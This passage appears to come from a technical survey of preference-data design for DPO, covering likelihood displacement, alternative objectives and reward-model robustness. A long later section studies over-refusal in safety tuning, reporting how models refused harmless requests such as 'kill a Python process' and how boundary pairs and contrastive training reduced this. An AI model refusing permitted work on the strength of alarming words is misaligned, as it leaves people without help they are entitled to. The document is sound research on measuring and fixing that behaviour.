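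Edit distance failed the same test. Training made the chosen responses more likely at almost every level of similarity, and the few decreases were small. So a small edit distance isn't a reliable warning sign in general. However, the pairs in these datasets come from ordinary chat, and most weren't made by flipping a verdict. Some are nearly identical for no good reason. In one UltraFeedback pair shown in *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the chosen and rejected responses are both "Female."

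CHES cannot distinguish a flipped pair from a pair of near-synonyms if the two responses differ only in their final token. It uses the model's state before each token, so H⁺ and H⁻ are equal and the score is 0, whether the final tokens are "kind" and "rude" or "kind" and "nice". A score of 0 is also the highest possible for two responses whose sums are equally large, so a strict CHES filter would probably discard short flipped pairs with the verdict at the end, even though the "Yes" and "No" results suggest that these are mostly safe. Builders who use such pairs should check what happens to the chosen responses during training instead of relying on the score.

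### A refusal dataset that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. They had each model write two responses to each request and used another model to label each response as a refusal or not. They marked refusals as preferred over non-refusals, and if both responses were of the same type, a reward model chose between them.

DPO training reduced refusals, the opposite of its intended effect. On the training requests, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B. Both models already refused most of the requests, so in more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. Training a model to prefer one refusal to another made both less likely and compliance more likely, much as training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" made "Yes" more likely.

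Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores solved the problem and raised the refusal rate, and keeping up to 15% worked about as well. Adding a loss term that rewards the model for giving the chosen response a higher probability also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less than filtering did. Pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have high CHES scores, and training on either kind alone lowered the refusal rate.

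People often cite this experiment as an argument against similar pairs, but it also supports using pairs with opposite stances. The pairs least likely to cause displacement usually contained one refusal and one compliant answer. A program that flips a response would produce that contrast every time, but its flipped responses might read less naturally than ones the model wrote itself.

### Objectives that resist displacement

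Builders who don't want to discard pairs can change the loss instead. DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected response's part of the margin by a number between 0 and 1. With a multiplier of 0.75, the outcome in the earlier example (chosen down 2, rejected down 6) gives an adjusted margin of 2.5. If the chosen response instead goes up 2 and the rejected one goes down 2, the adjusted margin is 3.5. DPO treats the two outcomes as equal, while DPO-Shift favors the one in which the chosen response gains. But the model separates the two responses less sharply, so Yang and colleagues recommend a multiplier close to 1.

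In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to how DPO penalizes a model for moving away from the reference model. DPO's penalty function is *t* log *t*, where *t* is the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one. This function is lowest at *t* = 1/e, about 0.37. They prove that some of the best solutions under the DPO loss therefore cut the probability of every response in the training data, including the chosen ones, to 37% of its original value or less. A penalty function that is lowest at *t* = 1 or above avoids this particular problem. They show that this condition is necessary for preventing displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

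SquaredPO uses (log *t*)²/2, which is lowest at *t* = 1. This effectively divides β by *t* for each response, so β doubles if the response's probability halves. Lowering the rejected response's log-probability by 1.2 then improves the loss as much as lowering it by 4 does under DPO with the same β, which reduces the incentive to lower it further.

SquaredPO was tested by training Llama 3 8B to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared each trained model's summaries with those of the original model, and the table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries.

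| Passes through the data | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

Longer training did damage under DPO but not under SquaredPO, though SquaredPO's summaries were barely better than the original model's. The chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO. Of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first pass, 99.6% kept losing probability in every later pass under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO.

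Two other methods keep similar pairs in the data because these can still carry information. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) presents MixDPO, which accounts for the difficulty of the pairs during training. With Llama 3 8B and UltraFeedback, MixDPO did better than DPOP and than DPO with an added likelihood term. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends ComPO, a method first presented in 2025. ComPO makes small random changes to the model and looks for ones that make the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. An outcome like the one in the worked example, where both likelihoods fall, wouldn't meet this standard.

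Many builders still filter. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026) describes a DPO dataset that excludes pairs with similar quality scores and pairs whose wording overlaps by more than 95% on ROUGE-L, a standard measure. An overlap filter like this would keep a short pair such as "It is kind to protect the feelings of others" and its flipped version, but it would remove any pair that differs in just one word if the responses are longer than 20 words.

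### Rewards that attach to words

A model trained on a flipped pair may learn to prefer the word "kind" to "rude" in that position without learning to prefer the stance the chosen response expresses. This can happen even if the chosen response remains likely.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* by comparing two kinds of reward model. An explicit reward model calculates a score from the language model's internal representation of the whole response. An implicit reward model's score is β log(π/π₀), the quantity that DPO compares for the two responses. They trained both kinds on the same pairs with the same loss.

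The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four responses that agreed, which were always chosen, and four that disagreed, which were always rejected. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned to rank these eight responses perfectly. On paraphrases of the responses, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly. The implicit models usually preferred disagreement and were right only about 2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

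Training a model on one pair of words may not help it with others. Suppose, for example, that a model answers "Yes" 40% of the time, "No" 30%, "Sure" 20% and "Nope" 10%. Training it to prefer "Yes" to "No" could raise "Yes" to 60%, lower "No" to 10%, and leave the other two unchanged. "Sure" and "Nope" would then both have an implicit reward of 0, despite their opposite meanings. In a simplified setting with one-token responses, Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model trained this way does no better than chance on new tokens.

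In longer responses, the result can be worse than chance. The probabilities of the next tokens add up to 1, so making "agree" more likely takes probability from other words that fit the same place, including "concur". The analysis by Razin and colleagues shows that training can lower the reward of responses that resemble the chosen one in meaning but share few of its tokens, and raise the reward of responses that resemble the rejected one. An explicit reward model is less vulnerable because "I agree" and "I concur" have similar internal representations.

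The experiment used only eight responses and models of no more than 1.5 billion parameters, so it shows an extreme case. With a larger, more varied dataset and models of up to 8 billion parameters, implicit models were still less reliable than explicit ones on paraphrased or translated responses. But they did as well or better when the subject changed, such as from general chat to mathematics or code. The result is therefore mainly a warning about repetitive wording, which is what a program produces when it flips verdicts using a short list of opposites. A builder can reduce the risk by writing each verdict in several ways and keeping some wordings for the test.

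Ordinary preference data can also reward particular wording. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) found in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* that both the raters behind preference datasets and open reward models favor responses that use the phrase "rather than". The phrase was seven times as common in language-technology papers from 2026 as in those from 2019. They suspect preference training is responsible for the increase, because a rater who sees one response at a time can't notice how tiresome the phrase becomes over a whole text.

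### Testing reward models on reversed meanings

The main robustness tests for reward models change the wording and keep the meaning. *reWordBench* (2025) applies such edits to the inputs of leading reward models, which makes some of them do significantly worse than chance. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores made it more robust, including to other kinds of edit. On one set of difficult chat examples, this training roughly halved the loss of accuracy. *DynaCF* (2026) changes the formatting, length or tone of the chosen response and measures how much its lead over the rejected one changes.

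A model could pass these tests by ignoring all small edits, but it would then fail on flipped pairs. The closest evidence on negation comes from image generation. *NegT2IBench* (2026) tests how well automatic scores measure whether an image follows a prompt, including prompts that ask for something to be absent. When the only requirement was a negative one, the rankings from all six similarity and reward scores agreed much less with the correct rankings, and some tended toward the reverse order. AI judges also answered questions about each image in an affirmative and a negated form. Their answers should have changed every time, but one judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, changed its answer in 77.5% of cases, and an older and smaller one, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, did so in only 40.7%.

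These models judge images, so the results don't carry over to moral statements. But a similar test for text would be easy to build from flipped pairs. A good reward model should give "Protecting feelings is kind" and "It is considerate to protect feelings" similar scores, and give "Protecting feelings is rude" a much lower one. Testing only the paraphrases would favor models that ignore small edits, and testing only the flips could favor models that prefer particular words.

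### Small revisions that helped

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, argue that the two responses in a pair should be similar. If they differ in length, tone and content, a model can't learn from the pair which difference made one better. In their method, CLAIR, the model being trained writes a response, and a stronger model improves it with as few changes as possible. The original is the rejected response and the revision is the chosen one.

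They also designed a loss, APO-zero, that separately rewards raising the chosen response's probability and lowering the rejected one's. The benefit from lowering the rejected response's probability levels off, so, unlike in DPO, it can't offset an unlimited fall in the chosen response's probability.

Llama 3 8B was trained on four datasets with the same 32,000 prompts. Each cell in the table shows the largest gain during training, in percentage points, on two versions of a benchmark of difficult questions.

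| How the pairs were made | DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger model minimally revised the response (CLAIR) | +0.55 / +5.05 | +7.65 / +5.95 |
| A judge chose between two of the model's own responses | +4.00 / +5.20 | +4.65 / +5.35 |
| A judge chose between other models' responses | +1.10 / +4.30 | +0.80 / +4.65 |
| A stronger model wrote a new response, always chosen | −5.00 / −3.10 | −1.70 / −4.85 |

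The first and last rows both use a stronger model's responses as the chosen ones, but only the first keeps the changes small. The difference in their results is strong evidence that small, relevant contrasts can help. But the benefit depends on the training objective. Under DPO, the minimally revised pairs did no better than pairs of the model's own responses, and they did worse on the first version of the benchmark.

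CLAIR's pairs are also much less alike than flipped ones. On average, the two responses shared only 43% of their combined vocabulary, whereas a flipped pair can share everything except one word. CLAIR also creates each pair by correcting the faults in a response the model produced, while synthetic negation spoils a good response. If the model would almost never have written "It is rude to protect the feelings of others", lowering the probability of that sentence does little to change its behavior.

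### Opposite prompts

A builder can also reverse the instruction and let the model write both responses. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) gave a model the same conversation twice, first with a note asking for a harmless reply and then with one asking for a harmful reply. They marked the first reply as chosen without checking it. As in synthetic negation, the label came from how the text was made, but the two replies could differ in much more than a verdict word.

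Yang and colleagues compared two ways of using a language model to produce preference data. One used opposite prompts, and the other had the model write two replies to the same prompt and judge which was better. They trained a preference model on each kind of data and measured how often it agreed with human judgments of harmlessness. With data from a 7-billion-parameter model, agreement was 52.4% for opposite prompts and 35.6% for judged replies. With data from a 30-billion-parameter model, it was 55.9% and 45.7%. Opposite prompts were clearly better, but only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

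The advantage of automatic labels shrank as the models improved. Yang and colleagues also tested having the model relabel the replies from opposite prompts. With the smaller model, GPT-4 preferred the system trained on automatic labels in 86% of harmlessness comparisons, but with the larger model, that fell to 55%. For writing story outlines, relabeling worked better with the larger model. Current models are far more capable than either, so automatic labels probably have less of an advantage now.

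RLCD used a separate preference model and reinforcement learning, and Yang and colleagues did not test DPO. Their results support using opposite pairs to train an explicit reward model, but don't show whether DPO would make the chosen replies less likely.

### Arguments for the wrong verdict

*Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes a model that evaluates other models' answers. The model's training data come closest to flipped pairs with explanations. For questions with two possible verdicts, such as "Yes" and "No", its developers labeled the correct verdict as chosen and the opposite as rejected. For scores from 1 to 5, the rejected score was two points away from the correct one. They then prompted a language model to write a critique arguing for each verdict.

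The critique failed to support its verdict in 0.8% of the chosen responses and 23.7% of the rejected ones. A model asked to defend a wrong verdict will sometimes give the reasons for the right one, so a critique may correctly explain why an answer is good and then call it bad. The makers filtered out the mismatched chosen responses but kept the mismatched rejected ones.

Leaving the mismatched rejected responses in the data could teach the model that a verdict should follow from its reasons, since those responses break that rule. But it could also make sound reasoning less likely, because DPO lowers the probability of the whole rejected response, not just its last word. The finished model's critiques and verdicts disagreed in only about 0.1% of tests, which suggests the first effect was stronger or the second did little harm.

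Selene Mini was trained using DPO with an added term that rewards the model for making the chosen response likely, which should limit displacement. It averaged 0.756 across three types of evaluation task, compared with 0.660 for Llama 3.1 8B, from which it was trained. The paper does not isolate the effect of the reversed verdicts, so they may account for only part of the gain. Still, the result shows that reversed verdicts can be part of a successful preference dataset. In 30% of the training pairs, the responses contained only verdicts and no critique, so those pairs are very similar to synthetic negation.

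### Choosing pairs and an objective

The safest flipped pairs for DPO are short, have clearly opposite verdicts and put the verdict at the end. If the preferred response in such a pair loses probability during training, that probability will likely go to other ways of expressing the same verdict. The wording should vary across pairs, because DPO can otherwise teach a preference for particular words.

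Ordinary DPO is a poor choice for long responses that differ in only a few words. The simplest change is to add a likelihood term for the chosen response, and APO-zero has the best results on minimally revised pairs. APO-zero suits pairs whose chosen response is better than what the model already writes. If the chosen response is worse, making it more likely could lower the quality of the model's answers, which is one reason to start from the model's own mistakes when possible.

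An explicit reward model is a better choice if the aim is to recognize a stance in unfamiliar wording, though it requires a second stage of training. No objective can correct for a pair whose label is wrong or whose two responses are equally good. Whichever objective they use, builders should record both the margin and the log-probability of the chosen responses on held-out pairs. If the margin rises while the chosen responses become less likely, sampling new answers from the model will show whether the probability has moved to paraphrases or to the opposite view.

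## Opposite pairs in refusal training

A moral statement contains a verdict that a program can reverse, but most requests don't. For example, "How do I kill a Python process?", a question about stopping a computer program, contains no verdict on whether the user should get an answer. In refusal training, the verdict is the model's response, which either answers the request or refuses it. A dataset builder can make an opposite example by reversing that response or editing the request, but only some of these changes affect which response is right.

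| Edit | Result | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| None | How do I kill a Python process? | answer |
| Reverse the response | The same question, followed by a refusal | still answer |
| Swap the alarming word | How do I stop a Python process? | answer |
| Negate the request | How do I avoid killing a Python process? | answer |
| Change the target | How do I kill a person? | refuse |
| Keep the subject and change what the user wants | How do I kill the processes on my neighbor's computer to ruin her work? | refuse |

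Reversing the response is the method most similar to synthetic negation, but it leaves the request unchanged, so the new label is wrong. The reversed response can still serve as the rejected one in a preference pair. Pairs of one refusal and one answer were also the least likely to reduce refusals in the DPO experiment by Razin and colleagues. But such a pair covers only one request, so it doesn't teach the model how that request differs from one that should get the opposite response.

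Swapping a word is more useful as a test. In *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), researchers took harmless requests that models had refused and replaced one word with a synonym that has no harmful associations. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models, while replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2 points. The meaning was the same, so the models were reacting to the word itself, though one word explains only part of the refusals.

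Negating a harmful request usually produces a harmless one. For example, a question about breaking into an account becomes a question about preventing break-ins. *The Safety Operator* (2026) leaves phrases such as "security measures to prevent" out of its pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, because models refuse requests with such phrases about 0% of the time. Models refused harmless prompts with a more ambiguous purpose 18% to 20% of the time, so those prompts give a model more to learn.

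The last row of the table and the original question form a boundary pair, which is a harmful and a benign request on the same subject that differ in what the user asks for. Boundary pairs correspond to contrast sets that change the facts of a moral example. In both cases, a person has to decide each label.

### XSTest

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is the standard test for over-refusal. It has 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, 25 in each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings ("kill a Python process") or a figure of speech, and others have a harmless target (gutting a fish) or a fictional setting. The researchers then edited these prompts as little as possible to make 200 unsafe ones, such as a question about killing a person.

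Both examples in an opposite pair contain the same alarming word, so a model that refuses or complies based on that word alone gets only one of them right.

In 2023, the largest Llama 2 chat model, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts with a safe context, including one about killing someone in a video game. An early Mistral model refused almost none of the harmless prompts but answered most of the unsafe ones. GPT-4 did best, fully refusing 6.4% of the harmless prompts and 97.5% of the unsafe ones. Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals of harmless prompts to "lexical overfitting", an oversensitivity to certain words. A model could acquire it if "killing" appears mostly in harmful requests during training. They suggest training on contrasting examples as one remedy.

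XSTest is now too easy for the leading models. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026. The models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts, but 15.2% to 45.2% of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer collection.

Over-refusal is still severe in some subjects. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which uses prompts about biological research, refusal rates ranged from 0.6% to 94.9% across models. Three models refused more than half of the requests written to be legitimate. One of them, GPT-5.5, refused 57.9% of the benign requests but only 51.9% of the borderline ones, so its refusals didn't rise with the risk. A good XSTest score is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles other harmless requests, but the test can still show when new training has damaged a model.

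### Refusing one kind of political request

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, tried to teach a model to refuse requests for political manipulation, propaganda and targeted persuasion but keep answering factual questions about politics. They say the choice of boundary belongs to whoever deploys the model. Under their policy, a request for a compelling argument that Pakistan's army should disband counts as harmful, though a debate coach might want an answer.

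They built the training data in four steps:

1. A program generated about 40,000 harmful political prompts, varying the subject, the imagined user, the style and the length.
2. Qwen3-8B, the model they planned to train, responded to each prompt with an added instruction to refuse. A safety classifier, WildGuard, checked that the response was a refusal.
3. With one attempt per prompt, 19.88% of prompts produced no acceptable refusal. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced this to 0.20%.
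4. They trained Qwen to copy the refusals. When they added benign examples, a separate part of the loss kept the model's predictions on those examples close to the original model's.

After training for four passes on the refusals from repeated attempts, with no benign examples, Qwen refused 84.75% of harmful political prompts, up from 9.47%. On three general benchmarks of harmful requests, unsafe responses fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. But Qwen also refused 74% of XSTest's harmless prompts (185 of 250), up from 2% (5 of 250), an increase that tests using only harmful requests would have missed.

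**Boundary pairs.** A program turned harmful prompts into pairs. In one, the benign half asks what role the Australian Border Force played in a 2020 refugee policy, and the harmful half tells the model to argue that the agency's enforcement was malicious. López-Ávila and colleagues added only the benign halves, 4,986 of them, to data that already contained refusals. They tested the model on 1,539 other pairs:

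| | Without the benign halves in training | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Benign requests refused | 32.94% | 4.16% |
| Harmful requests refused | 91.88% | 87.72% |

The model stopped refusing about 443 benign requests and about 64 harmful ones. The percentages imply that it handled both halves correctly in at most 67.1% of pairs before and at least 83.6% after. This is a large improvement, though a deployer who considers the harmful requests very dangerous might not accept a model that answers more of them.

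The 74% figure comes from a run that used refusals from repeated attempts, whereas the boundary-pair test used refusals from single attempts. So these results don't show that boundary pairs can repair the damage on XSTest, and another comparison suggests that they can't. Adding a rebuilt set of benign halves cut refusals of benign political requests from 53.0% to 4.6% in Qwen and from 82.0% to 28.7% in a second model, but refusals on XSTest stayed at 13.2% in Qwen and rose from 18.0% to 19.2% in the second model. The pairs apparently taught both models which political requests to refuse, but not how to handle XSTest prompts such as questions about killing computer processes.

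Other benign data did reduce refusals on XSTest. Replacing another model's answers to a set of ordinary requests with Qwen's own lowered refusals from 15.2% to 5.2%. López-Ávila and colleagues also got large reductions from about 12,000 harmless prompts with alarming words. These prompts cover 18 types, including all ten of XSTest's, so that improvement is less surprising.

The next table shows results for three mixtures, each averaged over two training runs, after twelve passes through the data. "Unsafe elsewhere" is the rate of unsafe responses on the three general benchmarks.

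| Training data | Harmful halves refused | Benign halves refused | XSTest harmless prompts refused | Unsafe elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 95.6% | 63.6% | 70.0% | 0.2% |
| Refusals and ordinary requests | 89.8% | 31.0% | 3.0% | 20.6% |
| Refusals, ordinary requests and benign halves | 87.4% | 1.8% | 9.0% | 19.0% |

The mixtures also differ in how the researchers obtained the refusals and answers, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of any one ingredient. But both mixtures with benign data reduced over-refusal while losing most of the general safety gain, ending near 20% unsafe responses compared with 26% before training. The ordinary requests probably caused the loss, since adding benign halves to a similar mixture barely changed the rate (18.5% to 18.2%).

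All of this evidence concerns one subject, and most of it comes from one small model. López-Ávila and colleagues report no confidence intervals. They used WildGuard both to select the training refusals and to score the refusal tests, and the same kind of generator produced the training pairs and the test pairs.

The pairs may also contain an artefact. In both pairs the researchers print, the benign half is a question beginning with "What" and the harmful half is an instruction beginning with "Advocate" or "Write". If most pairs follow this pattern, the model could learn to answer questions and refuse instructions. Dataset builders can check for this with a classifier given only the first word, and can add benign instructions such as "Write a neutral summary of the debate."

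### The harmless parts of harmful requests

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace over-refusal to the harmless wording that harmful requests contain. In their example, a user wants help making a video in which actors pose as real customers. A model trained to refuse this request also learns to associate refusal with "Can you help me" and "create a video", which are common in harmless requests.

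To fix this, the researchers taught the model to answer harmless requests that contain the same cues. They had GPT-4o edit each harmful training request just enough to remove the harm. For example, a request about stealing documents from a filing cabinet became one about retrieving them legally. If GPT-4o wouldn't answer the edited version, the researchers tried again. The harmful original stayed in the training data with its refusal, so the two requests work much like a boundary pair.

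Xue and colleagues compared 248 of these matched examples with about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. They started from a version of Llama 3 8B that rarely refuses anything.

| | Before training | With 22,000 generic examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat requests refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| School math problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
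| Harmless but alarming requests refused (OR-Bench) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched examples greatly reduced over-refusal, but the model answered more harmful requests. Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals below the level before training, but by their own figures this model refused more than it did before training on all five benign benchmarks. They counted refusals by searching for phrases like "Sorry, I cannot", which can misclassify responses.

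The comparison probably overstates the advantage of the matched examples, because the generic ones did so badly. A model trained on 22,000 ordinary answers shouldn't refuse 96% of school math problems. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals, and it refused 41% of the OR-Bench prompts instead of nearly all of them. The starting model or the weight given to refusals in training may explain the difference. Either way, the results don't show that one matched example is generally worth about 90 generic ones.

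A second experiment by Xue and colleagues is more convincing. They rewrote the matched benign examples to be progressively less similar to the harmful requests. Refusals of ordinary chat requests rose from 21.1% to 54.6% and then 60.3%, while the share of harmful requests answered fell from 8.0% to about 4%. Closer matches therefore reduce refusals of ordinary requests but increase the share of harmful requests answered.

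That drawback can be larger with other training methods. After reinforcement learning with matched examples, the model answered 25.3% of SORRY-Bench's harmful requests, compared with 8.2% after reinforcement learning with generic ones.

### Refusal phrases tied to keywords

A program that adds refusals automatically would probably use a stock phrase, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that." Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, found that such phrases make over-refusal worse. They trained models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, and changed only the responses to the harmful requests. Some responses opened with a refusal phrase before giving reasons, while others gave only the reasons, for example that counterfeiting money is illegal. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B.

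| Training response to a harmful request | XSTest harmless prompts answered | Harmful requests answered (MaliciousInstruct) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrase, then reasons | 39% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44% | 4% |
| One of 15 refusal phrases, then reasons | 55% | 2% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 6% |
| Reasons that name the requested action | 80% | 5% |

"Thank you for asking!" did almost as much damage as a refusal phrase, even though it has nothing to do with refusing. This is probably because every harmful request in training got the same opening, so the model learned to produce that opening, and the warning after it, whenever a request looked similar. Varying the phrase helped, but dropping it helped more. These changes reduced safety only slightly, and none of these models answered more than 4% of the requests in AdvBench, a second set of harmful requests.

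Kim and Kim then tied the refusal phrase to one keyword at a time. For each of five keywords, they added the phrase only to responses whose request contained that word, about 51 of the 256. All other responses contained only reasons. They tested each model on 50 harmless requests per keyword. The table shows the share of these requests that each model answered.

| Keyword in the harmless request | No refusal phrase in training | Phrase tied to this keyword | Phrase tied to another keyword |
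|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80% | 70% | 80–86% |
| kill | 82% | 76% | 80–86% |
| money | 60% | 36% | 42% |
| steal | 64% | 52% | 64–70% |
| shoot | 88% | 72% | 88–90% |

With 50 requests per keyword, the 6-point drop for "kill" amounts to three requests. The result for "money" is also ambiguous, because the answer rate fell to 42% even when the phrase was tied to a different keyword. The drops for "steal" and "shoot" are clearer, because the model answered at least as many requests with those words as before when the phrase was tied to another keyword. The experiment shows that 51 examples can be enough to make a model refuse more requests containing a particular word.

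These results suggest that uniform responses can spoil even a good set of boundary pairs. The benign request in each pair should get a real answer, and the refusal of the harmful one should explain what is wrong with that particular request.

### Separating similar requests before safety tuning

Lu and colleagues address over-refusal by changing how a model represents requests before it learns to refuse any. They start from an approximation of how training on one request affects another. If a model trains on refusing a harmful request *x*, the change in the probability that it refuses another request *x′* is roughly proportional to their similarity:

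ΔP(refuse | *x′*) ∝ K(*x′*, *x*), where K(*x′*, *x*) = ∇z(*x′*) ∇z(*x*)ᵀ

Here z stands for the model's next-token scores, and ∇z describes how they respond to small changes in the model's parameters. K is large when the same parameter changes affect the scores for both requests, so learning to refuse one carries over to the other. Lu and colleagues found high similarity between harmful requests and harmless ones that sound alarming, and ordinary safety tuning didn't reduce it.

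They therefore added a stage of contrastive training before safety tuning, using XSTest's 250 harmless prompts and 500 harmful prompts from another collection. A loss function pulled together the model's internal representations of prompts in the same group and pushed the two groups apart. The researchers then did ordinary safety tuning with 20,000 general examples and 1,000 refusals.

Each cell in the table gives results for three methods, in this order: safety tuning alone, safety tuning with XSTest's harmless prompts added as ordinary examples, and safety tuning after the contrastive stage. Quality is how often a judge model preferred the model's answers to those from safety tuning alone, so the first quality number is always 50%.

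| Model | OR-Bench harmless prompts answered | Safe responses to harmful requests | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 72% / 69% / 83% | 72% / 77% / 81% | 50.0% / 50.1% / 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34% / 53% / 71% | 95% / 95% / 94% | 50.0% / 49.9% / 45.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% / 59% / 85% | 93% / 91% / 91% | 50.0% / 49.7% / 46.0% |

The contrastive stage made all three models answer many more harmless requests, with little or no loss of safety. However, the larger two models gave lower-quality answers afterward. Llama also lost some knowledge, with its score on one science test falling from 45% to 39%, though Qwen2.5 7B improved on some tests. The middle number in each cell comes from a control that used the same harmless prompts as ordinary training examples. This helped much less, so the gain comes largely from contrasting the harmless prompts with harmful ones.

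However, this isn't evidence that matched pairs help, because the harmful prompts weren't edits of the harmless ones. The two groups also came from different sources, so the model may have learned to separate them partly by style, though the gains on OR-Bench make it unlikely that style explains everything. Repeating the experiment with XSTest's own unsafe prompts, which do match the harmless ones, would show whether matching helps.

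### Wording, intent and consequences

The strongest test of whether a model reacts to wording or to consequences changes each while holding the other fixed. Two words for stopping a process and two owners of the computer give four requests:

| | ...a frozen process on my laptop? | ...the processes on my neighbor's laptop to ruin her work? |
|---|---|---|
| How do I kill... | answer | refuse |
| How do I stop... | answer | refuse |

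Neither verb predicts the response. *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (Wu, Quan and colleagues, 2025) builds a benchmark of 150 groups of four requests on this principle. Each request pairs a background sentence that sounds either alarming or innocent with a question whose answer would be either dangerous or harmless.

All 12 open models tested made many errors when the wording and the consequences didn't match. Llama 3 8B wrongly refused 64.6% of the time and wrongly answered 17.9% of the time. Gemma 3 12B had the opposite problem, with 18.5% wrong refusals and 68.6% wrong answers. Which of these two models ranks higher therefore depends on which kind of error is measured.

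Wu and colleagues also produced 4,000 training responses that reason about what would happen if the model complied. They compared these with 4,000 responses that used ordinary safety reasoning and drew on the same pool of prompts. Mistral 7B trained on the consequence-based responses answered more of XSTest's harmless prompts (67.9%, compared with 62.4%) and fewer of SORRY-Bench's harmful ones (15.9%, compared with 22.2%). A Qwen model also improved on both, but by less. These results are notable because most other methods in this section reduced over-refusal but made models somewhat less safe. However, the training used individual requests, so the results support teaching models about consequences but aren't evidence for pairing.

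Together, the studies make it likely that the most useful pairs change the user's intent or the consequence of answering. The benign political requests helped because they asked for something different about the same subject, and the edited versions of harmful requests helped most when they stayed close to the originals. The evidence is indirect because none of these studies compared pairs that change only the wording with an equal number that change the intent. Pairs that change only the wording are still worth including, as long as both versions keep the same response, because they teach the model that a word alone doesn't determine whether to refuse.

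Some requests don't fit either half of a pair. Kim and Kumar (2026) point out in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* that many ambiguous prompts have both a harmful and a benign reading. They argue that training a model to reason before it answers only partly solves this, because the reasoning often confirms a decision the model has already made. "How do I get into a locked laptop?" could come from its owner or from a thief, so a builder who labels it "answer" or "refuse" has to guess which. A better training response would be safe in both cases, such as advising the user to take the laptop and proof of purchase to the manufacturer.
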